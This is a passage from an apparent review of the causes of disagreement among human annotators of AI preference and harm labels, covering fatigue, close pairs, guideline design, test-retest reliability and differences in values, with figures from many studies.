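High agreement on mathematics and code therefore depends mainly on external checks: a key for short answers, tests for programs and a kernel for formal proofs. Expertise also helps. The judges of the Open Proof Corpus reached 90.4% agreement largely by reading, although they were looking for errors they could show to one another. When judges were asked how insightful a proof was or which program was nicer to use, agreement fell to about the level of preference labels, even among those who knew the subject well.

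## How much disagreement comes from fatigue, close pairs and unclear instructions?

Preference annotators rarely have an answer key or a test to consult, but they may also disagree because they are tired or careless, because the two responses are nearly equal in quality, or because the instructions are unclear about what the question means. On current evidence, fatigue explains little of the disagreement, although hardly anyone has measured its effect on preference labels. Close pairs and unclear instructions explain more. A detailed guideline can remove most of the disagreement about a harm label, partly by telling annotators whose view to apply.

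### Tired annotators

Annotators who have been reading for hours may check details less carefully. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) analysed several hundred thousand judgments by people Bing hires to rate how well web pages answer a query. The judges chose one of five labels from "bad" to "perfect", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Scores rose by 1.09 points for every hour of a working session. Judges also spent less time on each page as they went on, and their scores became more alike. Thomas and colleagues think that tired judges probably assumed a page was adequate instead of checking it.

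Neighbouring labels are 25 points apart on this scale, so on balance about one label in 23 had moved up a step after an hour. Time of day had a somewhat larger effect, with scores almost two points above average at 2 p.m. and well below average between 2 and 6 a.m. Shifts of this size can hide the difference between two versions of a search engine, which is at most a few points, but they would seldom make two judges choose different labels for the same page. Bing trained and audited its judges and paid them by the hour, and Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among workers with less training and more reason to hurry.

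Fatigue can lower or raise agreement. If tired annotators drift toward the same favourable label, they will agree more often, even though their labels depend less on what they are judging. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a fall in agreement among three annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. In the later batches, two of them more often gave the same label five or more times in a row, and kappa fell most steeply in those batches. With only three annotators, a lapse by one could account for much of the fall.

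Researchers at Stanford University studied 6,400 crowdworkers who made 8.89 million image annotations over nine months. The workers generally got faster without a drop in quality, and fatigue affected only a small proportion of them. However, crowdworkers can usually stop when they are tired, and describing a picture is probably less demanding than comparing two long answers.

There is very little direct evidence on how fatigue affects preference labels. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality declined by 0.08 per hour when annotators chose between two responses and by 0.06 when they used a five-point scale. Each group had only five annotators, so one person who tired quickly could have produced the difference.

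In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI worried that labelers' standards might drift over the project. In most batches they included comparisons between summaries from the same two sources, and the share of labelers who preferred one source stayed about the same. A large change in average taste over the project is therefore unlikely, but labelers' judgment could still have declined over an afternoon.

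Outsiders can seldom check for such a decline because preference datasets rarely record breaks, workload or time on task, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They hypothesize that stressful conditions, such as also having to label disturbing material for part of the day, could push many annotators' choices in the same direction, and they propose ways to test this. Averaging would not remove such a shift, and agreement rates would not reveal it.

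### Order, pay and attention

Earlier items can also influence how people judge later ones. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges first saw 20 documents of high, medium or low quality. Those who started with poor documents scored the next ones about 0.3 points higher on a four-point scale than those who started with good documents. In another experiment, judges instead tended to repeat the label they had just given. Either effect could make two annotators disagree if they see the same items in a different order, but neither experiment involved pairs of AI responses.

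*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that qualified human evaluators' judgments of pairs of responses were often inconsistent when the order of the responses was reversed. The researchers gave the two orders to different people so that nobody could rely on memory. The inconsistency therefore includes ordinary disagreement between two people, and the effect of order alone remains unknown.

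The effect of pay is also unknown. Bing and OpenAI both paid by the hour, which removes one reason to rush, but neither compared rates or methods of payment.

Companies often try to catch careless annotators with attention checks, which are items that have an obvious answer or tell the annotator which answer to give. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers tested eight people who were to label German TikTok comments about immigrants. They dropped one who failed the attention checks and another who passed them but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the others on whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively. The second person may have been careless, or may have read carefully and judged by a different standard. Dropping that person raises agreement in either case.

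In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), annotators who passed attention checks still rated similar items inconsistently. Careful annotators can also share a mistake. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking and Blunsom, 2023), models wrote more and less assertive versions of their answers, and the tone skewed how many factual errors annotators reported.

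Training and supervision probably help, but their separate effects are hard to measure. For *Play Favorites* (2025), an in-house team rated model responses after training on detailed guidelines, and anyone who repeatedly failed attention checks was removed. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, and on average they matched a more experienced team on 91% of a test set. Most responses received similar scores, so much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. The study also had no untrained group for comparison.

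### Annotators who ask a language model

Letting an AI model do the work is a newer form of carelessness. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect data from crowdworkers, and 44% said they had seen language-model use in their data. The survey covered tasks in which people write text, and the most common warning signs were a distinctive style and very fast work. Preference labels have no writing style, so of these two signs only speed could show that a label came from a model.

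Annotators who copy a model's choices would tend to raise agreement without adding any human judgment. Suppose that any two honest annotators agree on 63% of pairs, and that each also agrees with a certain model on 63%. If a third of all annotators start copying that model's choice on every pair, two annotators picked at random will both be copying one time in nine. If the model always gives the same answer to the same pair, two annotators who copy it will always agree, which raises overall agreement to about 67%.

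Nobody knows how common it is for preference annotators to use language models. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) tests a way to detect unreliable labelers on toxicity and preference data, but it simulates those labelers. Some projects' instructions already cover the use of language models, including the guideline for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

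### Close pairs

Even alert annotators will often disagree when two responses are close in quality. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's summary study, in which labelers read Reddit posts and compared short summaries of them. Before seeing a post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then recorded their preference and confidence on a nine-point scale. The researchers, Stiennon and colleagues, also judged many of the pairs. The study's agreement rates exclude pairs on which someone had no preference.

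| Who judged | What they compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | Two varied summaries from one model trained with RLHF | about 65% |
| Two researchers | Two summaries from a model trained without RLHF | 73 ± 4% |
| Two researchers | A model's summary and a person's | about 80% |
| Two researchers, after discussion | Pairs they had discussed | about 95% |
| Two labelers | Training data | 72% |
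| One labeler and a researcher | Training data that several labelers had judged | 72% |
| Majority of three labelers and a researcher | The same data | 77% |

The researchers disagreed 35% of the time on the hardest comparisons, 27% on the middle group and 20% on the easiest. Making the middle group as easy as the easiest would therefore remove about a quarter of its disagreement. This probably understates the effect of close pairs, because the human summary wasn't always clearly better, so the easiest group must have contained some close pairs too. In a separate test, labelers preferred a large model's summaries to the human ones 43% of the time, even though that model had no RLHF training.

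The 95% agreement suggests that most disagreements between researchers did not reflect fixed differences of opinion, though in some cases one person may have given way. The researchers were also colleagues who had written the instructions together and wanted the same thing from a summary, so strangers with different ideas about what summaries are for might have agreed less often.

Majority voting raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which helps to show how close the pairs were. If all the disagreement had come from pairs on which everyone was guessing, voting would have left agreement at 72%. If every pair had been equally hard and all errors independent, voting would have raised it to about 78%. Sampling error could be a few points, but one summary seems to have been more popular than the other on most disputed pairs, whether the minority had made mistakes or had different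 tastes.

### Selecting for agreement selects easy pairs

A company can raise its agreement rate by giving annotators easier pairs. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that agreement depends largely on the gap in quality between two responses. In one of their examples from OpenAI's summary data, both summaries are about whether a road trip should revisit childhood places or go somewhere new, and the 22 votes split 11 to 11. In another, all 22 votes went to the same summary.

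One test of whether high agreement makes better training data compared four reward models, each trained on 2,000 comparisons. The four training sets were the comparisons with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced range of agreement and a random sample. The model trained on the balanced range predicted new preferences best, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. Stiennon and colleagues similarly found that leaving out labelers who agreed less with the others did not improve their reward model. They also found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including.

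The training data also affected which qualities the reward models learned to recognise. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The high-agreement model matched the experts' rankings better than the balanced model for factual consistency (a rank correlation of 0.75 against 0.35). It did worse for coherence (0.35 against 0.54) and for relevance, meaning whether a summary picked out the important points (0.51 against 0.74). Annotators may agree more readily about whether a summary has its facts right than about what matters most in a post. If so, a company that keeps only high-agreement pairs will lose many of the judgments it needs people to make.

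People can also change their verdict on a close pair when the question is asked differently. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators either scored each response or chose between two. They treated the responses as equal in 40.8% of pairs when scoring them and 30.9% when comparing them. When the scores and direct choices conflicted, annotators also disagreed more with one another about the direct choice.

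An 11–11 split might mean that two summaries are equally good, or that half the annotators want one thing from a summary and half want another. Calling every evenly split pair "close" would be circular and would hide the second possibility. OpenAI's comparison avoids this because it groups pairs by where the summaries came from, not by how people voted.

### Two questions in one

Annotators may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each may apply their meaning consistently, so asking them again would not expose the difference. Missing facts can have a similar effect, as with the incomplete patient details in HealthBench.

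A single question can also combine two conflicting criteria. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and warns of the legal consequences, while the other answers in full. The refusal is safer, but the full answer is more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked. An annotator who must pick the better response overall has to decide how much weight to give safety and helpfulness.

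Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, compared asking crowdworkers for one overall preference with asking them about helpfulness and safety separately. The crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time on overall preference, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Disagreement was therefore about 19% lower for helpfulness and 13% lower for safety than for overall preference. The researchers also checked a tenth of the labels. Of those, they approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

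These are useful gains, but about a third of the judgments still conflicted. Separating the questions also didn't remove the need to weigh helpfulness against safety. Dai and colleagues trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then trained the assistant to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. Because the researchers set that limit, the annotators no longer had to make the trade-off or disagree about it.

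### Same words, different screen

The layout of a labelling screen can change annotators' answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 crowdworkers to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The researchers gave everyone the same definitions but randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Annotators marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both labels appeared on one screen, and 33.5% when they went through all their tweets for hate speech and then again for offensive language.

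Because annotators were assigned to layouts at random, the layout probably caused this difference of about one label in 15. Annotators who went through their tweets twice also used the second label less often than annotators who started with that label. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have made the labels poorer on the second pass.

They also took the majority label of three annotators for each tweet and compared the majorities from different layouts. For hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.48 to 0.60. This is weaker evidence about layout, because different people labeled the tweets in each layout. Two groups of three using the same layout might not have agreed much more.

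Redesigning an annotation interface doesn't always improve agreement. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained annotators at Google chose the best of five summaries with an average kappa of 0.59. The researchers then built a new interface based on the annotators' complaints, with clearer text and a tool for highlighting words. Kappa fell to 0.46, then rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items. The annotators had used the old interface for six months, and the new task also asked them to rank several summaries, so the new interface may not have caused the drop. All six called the highlighting tool useful, although one never used it. A company therefore can't rely only on annotators' opinions to judge whether its instructions and tools are clear.

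### What a stricter guideline buys

The largest measured effect of instructions comes from a study of hate speech labels. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave them the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered according to their personal feelings, the second received a short definition of hate speech, and the third received a detailed guideline setting out the definition's criteria.

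| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Full guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The full guideline removed about three-quarters of the disagreement, while the short definition removed none. Annotators given the short definition disagreed about mostly the same posts as those who gave a personal view. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance rely on their own opinions. If that is also true of preference labels, a sentence or two explaining what "helpful" means will barely raise agreement.

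The experiment does not show that the guideline's definition of hate speech is right. Suppose another team wrote an equally detailed guideline with a different definition, for example one that allowed insults against political groups. Its annotators might also reach a kappa of 0.78, while disagreeing with the first team's annotators about every post that the two guidelines classify differently. Röttger and colleagues say explicitly that such a guideline makes people apply one specified belief. They recommend it when a company needs to enforce a policy, and asking for personal views when researchers want to know what people believe.

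A guideline makes part of the judgment easier to check. There is often a single right answer about whether a post breaks a written rule, even if there may not be one about whether the post is hateful, so an annotator who overlooks the rule has made an identifiable mistake. Others can also read and dispute the rule. In the tenant's case, if a company told annotators to prefer the shorter reply whenever both were accurate, they would agree far more often, but the company would still not know which reply serves the tenant better.

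Annotators working under strict guidelines can also agree often because the material is easy to label. For *HateDay* (2024), 36 annotators labelled tweets in several languages under detailed instructions, and the three assigned to each tweet all agreed 93.4% of the time. The tweets were meant to represent an ordinary day on Twitter, so much of the agreement is probably on posts that nobody would have flagged under any guideline.

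A guideline can raise agreement while making labels less accurate. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting coders to agree, and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of viewers' comic clips, in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would agree with that classification.

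## Would the same annotator give the same answer again?

Even rested annotators with clear instructions would sometimes disagree, either because someone made a mistake or because they hold different standards. Researchers can distinguish these causes only by asking the same annotators to label the same items again, and few have done so for preference labels. Existing studies suggest that annotators contradict their own earlier labels fairly often, mainly on items where they also disagree with each other.

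### Two explanations for the same 72%

Annotators who agree 72% of the time may all be trying to pick the same better response and getting it wrong 17% of the time. The same rate of agreement would also result if nobody made mistakes and 17% of people firmly preferred the less popular response on every pair.

Majority votes can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that a majority of three will agree with another person about 78% of the time, close to the 77% in OpenAI's summary study. A panel of a thousand couldn't distinguish them either, since it would split roughly 830 to 170 under either explanation.

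Self-agreement, also called test-retest reliability, helps show whether annotators disagree because of random mistakes or firm preferences. It measures how often one person gives the same label to the same item on two occasions. If all disagreement comes from random mistakes, a person's second label is no more likely to match their first than another annotator's label is. If it all comes from firm preferences, the second label always matches the first.

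| | Everyone errs 17% of the time | 17% of people firmly prefer the other response |
|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 72% | 72% |
| A majority of three agrees with another person | 78% | 78% |
| One person repeats their own label | 72% | 100% |

### When people both slip and differ

Real annotators probably do both. In an invented case, people repeat their own label 85% of the time and agree with one another 72% of the time. A slip is a label that differs from the one that person would usually give. People repeat a label when neither answer is a slip or both are, so a slip rate of about 8% produces self-agreement of 85%.

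Slips reduce the surplus of agreement over disagreement by the same factor whether the second label comes from the same person or from someone else. Write *s* for self-agreement, *a* for agreement between people, and *a*\* for the agreement there would be without slips. Then

2*a*\* − 1 = (2*a* − 1) / (2*s* − 1).

Here the ratio is 0.44/0.70, or 0.63, so *a*\* is about 81%. Removing every slip would cut disagreement from 28% to 19%. The remaining disagreement would be between the answers each annotator usually gives.

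This assumes that slips are equally common on all pairs. If they all fell on pairs where people's usual answers are evenly split, removing the slips would leave agreement at 72%, because two people would still match only half the time on those pairs. If they all fell on pairs where everyone's usual answer is the same, agreement would rise to 87%.

### Toxic comments labelled twice

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) apply a method based on this kind of calculation to real labels. They want to know each annotator's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if they judged an item repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers. They estimate the slip rate from how often annotators contradict themselves, then use it to work out how primary labels divide.

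Their largest dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, contains 1.8 million online comments that annotators marked as toxic or not. It includes 100,696 repeat labels. On comments that 55–60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted their own earlier label 29% of the time, which implies a slip rate of about 18%, compared with an average of 12%. Slips were therefore more common on contested comments, but they explain only part of the disagreement there. Removing slips at the 18% rate would change a 60–40 split to about 65–35.

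Gordon and colleagues then rescore classifiers, the programs that platforms use to flag comments, against each annotator's estimated primary label instead of the majority label that developers normally use. Their measure, ROC AUC, is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. One popular classifier fell from 0.97 to 0.73. No program could have done much better, because even one that always predicted the majority label would score 0.73.

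That perfect predictor of the majority scores 0.70 against people's raw labels, so removing slips makes up only about an eighth of its shortfall. The true share is probably larger, because the correction fell short when Gordon and colleagues checked it on cases where one person had labelled the same comment at least three times, which shows that person's usual answer more directly. It moved accuracy only 27% of the way from its value on raw labels to its value on these usual answers. On a second dataset, of ratings for adult content on web pages, the correction raised the best possible accuracy only from 79.1% to 79.5%, so nearly all the disagreement there seems to be between stable answers.

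For datasets without repeats, Gordon and colleagues estimate slips by predicting each person's labels from those of similar annotators. This is a poor substitute for repeats. On the adult-content ratings, it gives a slip rate of 22.6%, compared with 5.4% from repeats. On a word-meaning task, it gives 10%, although individual labels matched the majority 98.7% of the time, so few of them could have been slips.

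Labels on different items can still show that a person has stable habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. From a single label and explanation, a classifier identified the annotator 57% of the time, against 25% by chance. With an average of 50 labels and explanations, it succeeded 96% of the time. Some of the identifying information is writing style, such as the length of the explanations, so the result doesn't show that annotators would repeat any particular label.

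### Preference labels after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the most direct test of preference labels on AI responses, but the test is small. Participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. A model wrote both answers, one with access to facts about the participant and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 51 times (68%).

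Annotators repeated 74% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the difference could be chance, though it would make sense for people to waver more on close pairs. The researchers nevertheless dropped the slight preferences when they tested their models.

A tie the second time also counts as a changed answer in the 68% figure. Participants in the whole study called ties on 18% of pairs. If the ten who returned called ties at the same rate, they reversed only about 14% of their choices.

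If people repeat their own choices only 68% of the time, two people with the same preferences and the same rate of slips would also agree 68% of the time. Slips alone could then produce agreement rates within the usual published range of 60% to 80%. The 68% figure comes from only ten people, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. These people were also judging answers to their own questions, which annotators rarely do.

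Attentive annotators sometimes change their answers too. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. They gave exactly the same score for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, for form in 18 and for meaning in 19. They were evidently reading the responses, because when the researchers included pairs of identical responses, 46 of 48 ratings were the maximum score of 5. Repeating an exact score is harder than repeating a choice between two options, so these rates show more consistency than the same rates would for a two-option choice.

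Researchers rarely ask annotators to repeat harm labels either. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends self-consistency checks alongside agreement rates, but its authors knew of no earlier hate-speech study that had used such checks.

### Who should get the kidney?

Better evidence comes from moral choices. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in, for example, how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. In the larger of two studies, participants had up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers varied the layout to make the repeated comparisons harder to recognise.

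Three of the six comparisons were easy. Over 99% of choices on them went to the same patient, and individuals were just as consistent. On the other three, the split between patients ranged from 53–47 to 72–28, and 86–88% of a person's choices matched that person's usual one. Allowing for differences between participants, this means that people shown one of these three comparisons twice chose the same patient both times about 80% of the time.

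Two different people, by contrast, would have chosen the same patient only 50–60% of the time. By the formula above, removing slips would raise this to 65% at most. So most of the disagreement on these comparisons came from people having different usual answers. Boerstler and colleagues deliberately chose controversial comparisons, so these differences should explain less of the disagreement about ordinary preference labels.

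The wavering doesn't look like carelessness. Participants were asked to confirm every choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, averaging 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 to 10. They wavered most when their own apparent priorities ranked the two patients almost equally. In the invented example, slips would therefore fall mainly on pairs that divide people, which would put the gain from removing them toward the lower end of the range from 72% to 87%.

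The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices, which let them compare people on every possible pair of patients. Models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs, and models of the same person's separate sessions agreed on 80%. The 80% figure understates self-agreement. Even for an invented participant who always followed a fixed rule, models of separate sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs, because 60 choices per session are too few to recover the rule exactly.

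A larger study suggests that people may also change their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, 6–20% of a person's answers to a repeated kidney comparison differed from that person's most common answer, depending on the comparison. Models of the same person's choices also differed more when the sessions were further apart in time. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others changed in no clear direction. More than 800 others passed the attention checks but did not complete three sessions, and they may have been less consistent.

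Someone who chooses patient A in two sessions and patient B in the next three may have thought it over, while someone who goes back and forth probably hasn't settled on an answer. With only two labels from each person, these cases can look identical, so self-agreement can't always distinguish a slip from a change of mind. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention, but it is often impossible to tell which is which from the choices alone.

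### Answers without opinions

An annotator who gives different answers to the same question may have no opinion on it. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times. On several political issues, the earlier and later answers were only weakly related, as if many people had answered at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option, which many preference tasks don't.

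Psychologists later described a less extreme possibility, that people construct a preference when someone asks for it, from whatever comes to mind. The preference then depends on how the question is asked. Patients react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate, though both describe the same risk. People may choose one option over another and then score the rejected one higher. An annotator may prefer the four-sentence reply about the deposit when thinking about the tenant's anxiety, and the longer reply on another day when thinking about a court hearing.

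Collecting more labels for training can help when they reflect constructed preferences, which contain some information about what a person values, but not when they reflect non-attitudes, which contain none. Someone who picks the shorter reply three times out of four has a weak preference for it, and averaging over many labels can recover that preference. But this person would repeat their own choice only 62.5% of the time, and two or three labels on a single pair would not distinguish them from someone choosing at random.

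*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) assumes that annotators usually give their best judgment, and that labels vary because an item is ambiguous, a person is unsure, people really disagree, or more than one answer is correct. Variation of this kind is worth recording, unlike variation caused by non-attitudes.

### A greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels used to train AI models may not reflect real preferences, and test this on two datasets. In PRISM, people rated AI responses, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful prompts were, both on scales of about 100 points. The researchers used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%)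 were inconsistent.

Both rates include differences that annotators had good reason to make. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, and people should score different responses differently. In a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, reported in an appendix, 55% of those with identical prompts were inconsistent. The appendix's figures imply a rate of 52% for pairs whose prompts were only moderately similar. Most of the differences in score therefore probably reflect differences between the responses, because a measure of unstable opinions about the same thing should be much lower for identical prompts.

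The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of these pairs. Annotators scored the more harmful prompt clearly higher 106 times, as the researchers expected, but the 35.7% includes these cases as inconsistencies. For the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

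It is debatable whether two requests are equivalent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Annotators as a group also scored the second request 15 points lower, perhaps because maximising power sounds like a normal aim. Two questions about how to find weaknesses in an app make a better test because their average scores were almost the same, 48 and 49. Even so, 22% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart.

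In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello", a friendly offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether people may bury a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure hunt. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the response and the model were the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

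These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores conflicted, and left out identical items that people had scored consistently. They also assigned the categories afterwards, largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so they classed all 18 routine exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. Some of those raters may have had reasons for scoring differently, because the matching covered the prompt, response and model but not the earlier conversation. A polite acknowledgment may deserve a high score after good advice and a low one after useless answers.

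An annotator's ratings can also vary more than their preferences. Someone who scores everything 20 points lower in the afternoon will look inconsistent on a 100-point scale, but would still pick the same response from each pair.

### Which annotators count as inconsistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They measured consistency without repeated items. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of prompts. They then simulated panels of five people and counted a prompt as harmful if most of a panel scored it above 50.

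Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who gives a high score to everything about self-harm, including questions from people trying to stay safe, will count as more consistent than one who distinguishes safe questions from dangerous ones. This may help explain why the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that unstable judgments make labels too permissive, but it could equally mean that their measure favours people who judge by topic.

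The appendix also reports that panels from the more consistent half of annotators changed the majority label on 17 prompts, compared with 11 for panels from the less consistent half. Some labels would probably change with any selection of annotators, so a random half would have been a useful comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. They found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a company could not screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

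Their practical advice holds up better than their headline figures. They suggest showing annotators 5–8% of their items a second time, preferably in another session. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. If self-agreement were about 85%, that many repeats would measure it to within about three percentage points, which is enough to estimate how much disagreement comes from slips. Estimates for individual annotators would be much less precise. Someone whose true self-agreement is 85% could easily score anywhere from 70% to 100% on 20 repeated items.

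Asking annotators the same question twice also can't expose a mistake they make both times. An annotator who wrongly believes that the tenant's landlord has 21 days to return the deposit may prefer the reply with that deadline on both Monday and Thursday. The two labels will look the same as a settled preference for the more detailed reply.

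## Is the disagreement that remains about values?

Annotators may share the same values and still disagree after taking care, following clear instructions and looking again. In the case of the tenant's deposit, they could disagree for at least four reasons. They may have different tastes, if one likes short replies and the other long ones. They may read the request differently, if one thinks the tenant wants a next step and the other thinks the tenant wants everything a court might ask about. They may hold different beliefs about, for example, whether a letter usually persuades a landlord to pay. Or they may have different values. If the tenant had asked how to frighten the landlord, two annotators could agree about a reply's content and consequences and still disagree about whether a landlord who keeps other people's money deserves protection from threats.

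Only differences of the last kind are strictly disagreements about values. A company can let users set the length of replies, have the assistant ask what a user meant, and look up how often letters work, but none of this would settle whether it is acceptable to threaten a landlord. Published studies rarely separate the four kinds, but they give a rough idea of the proportions. On everyday requests, most of the visible disagreement seems to be about style and interpretation. Values probably matter more in judgments of harm, though nobody has measured how much.

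### Ten reasons for a split

*Diverging Preferences* gives the most detailed list of causes of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotators' labels for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four crowdworkers compared the two responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the difference between the scores served as the preference. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as split if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them felt strongly, which was the case for 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

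The researchers drew up a list of ten causes from 100 split pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The last column of the table matches each cause to the closest of the four kinds of disagreement above, which are not part of the researchers' scheme.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Closest kind |
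|---|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% | Taste |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% | Taste |
| Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% | Taste or reading |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% | Reading |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Belief |
| Refusal because of safety | 16% | 0% | Values or belief |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% | Belief or reading |
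| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% | Mixed |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% | Taste or values |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the candidate answers were 356 and 53 words long. Other disagreements came from underspecified requests. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described such a server in the first person and the other imitated its command prompt. Which was better depended on what the user meant, and one more sentence from the user would have settled that.

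Even the splits over safety may not be about values. In one, a user asked for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One response rejected the idea and the other listed some methods. Annotators might disagree about what people owe to animals, or only about whether a light tap does any harm. No HelpSteer2 split in the sample involved safety, probably because the two datasets use different prompts. MultiPref includes some that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote to provoke bad behaviour.

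### Are most splits something other than error?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from annotators' individual preferences rather than their mistakes. Their method can't establish this, because they inferred the causes from reading the items instead of asking the annotators. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so finding a length difference where annotators disagree doesn't show that it caused the disagreement. The researchers would also need to know how often responses differ in length when all annotators agree, and they don't report this. The people who coded the causes agreed only moderately with one another, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

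The list also has no category for annotators' own mistakes. "Errors" covers faults in the responses, such as an invented algorithm, which one annotator may notice and another miss. If an annotator misread a response or clicked the wrong button, the coders would have had to attribute the disagreement to something else, and they could usually have cited a difference in length.

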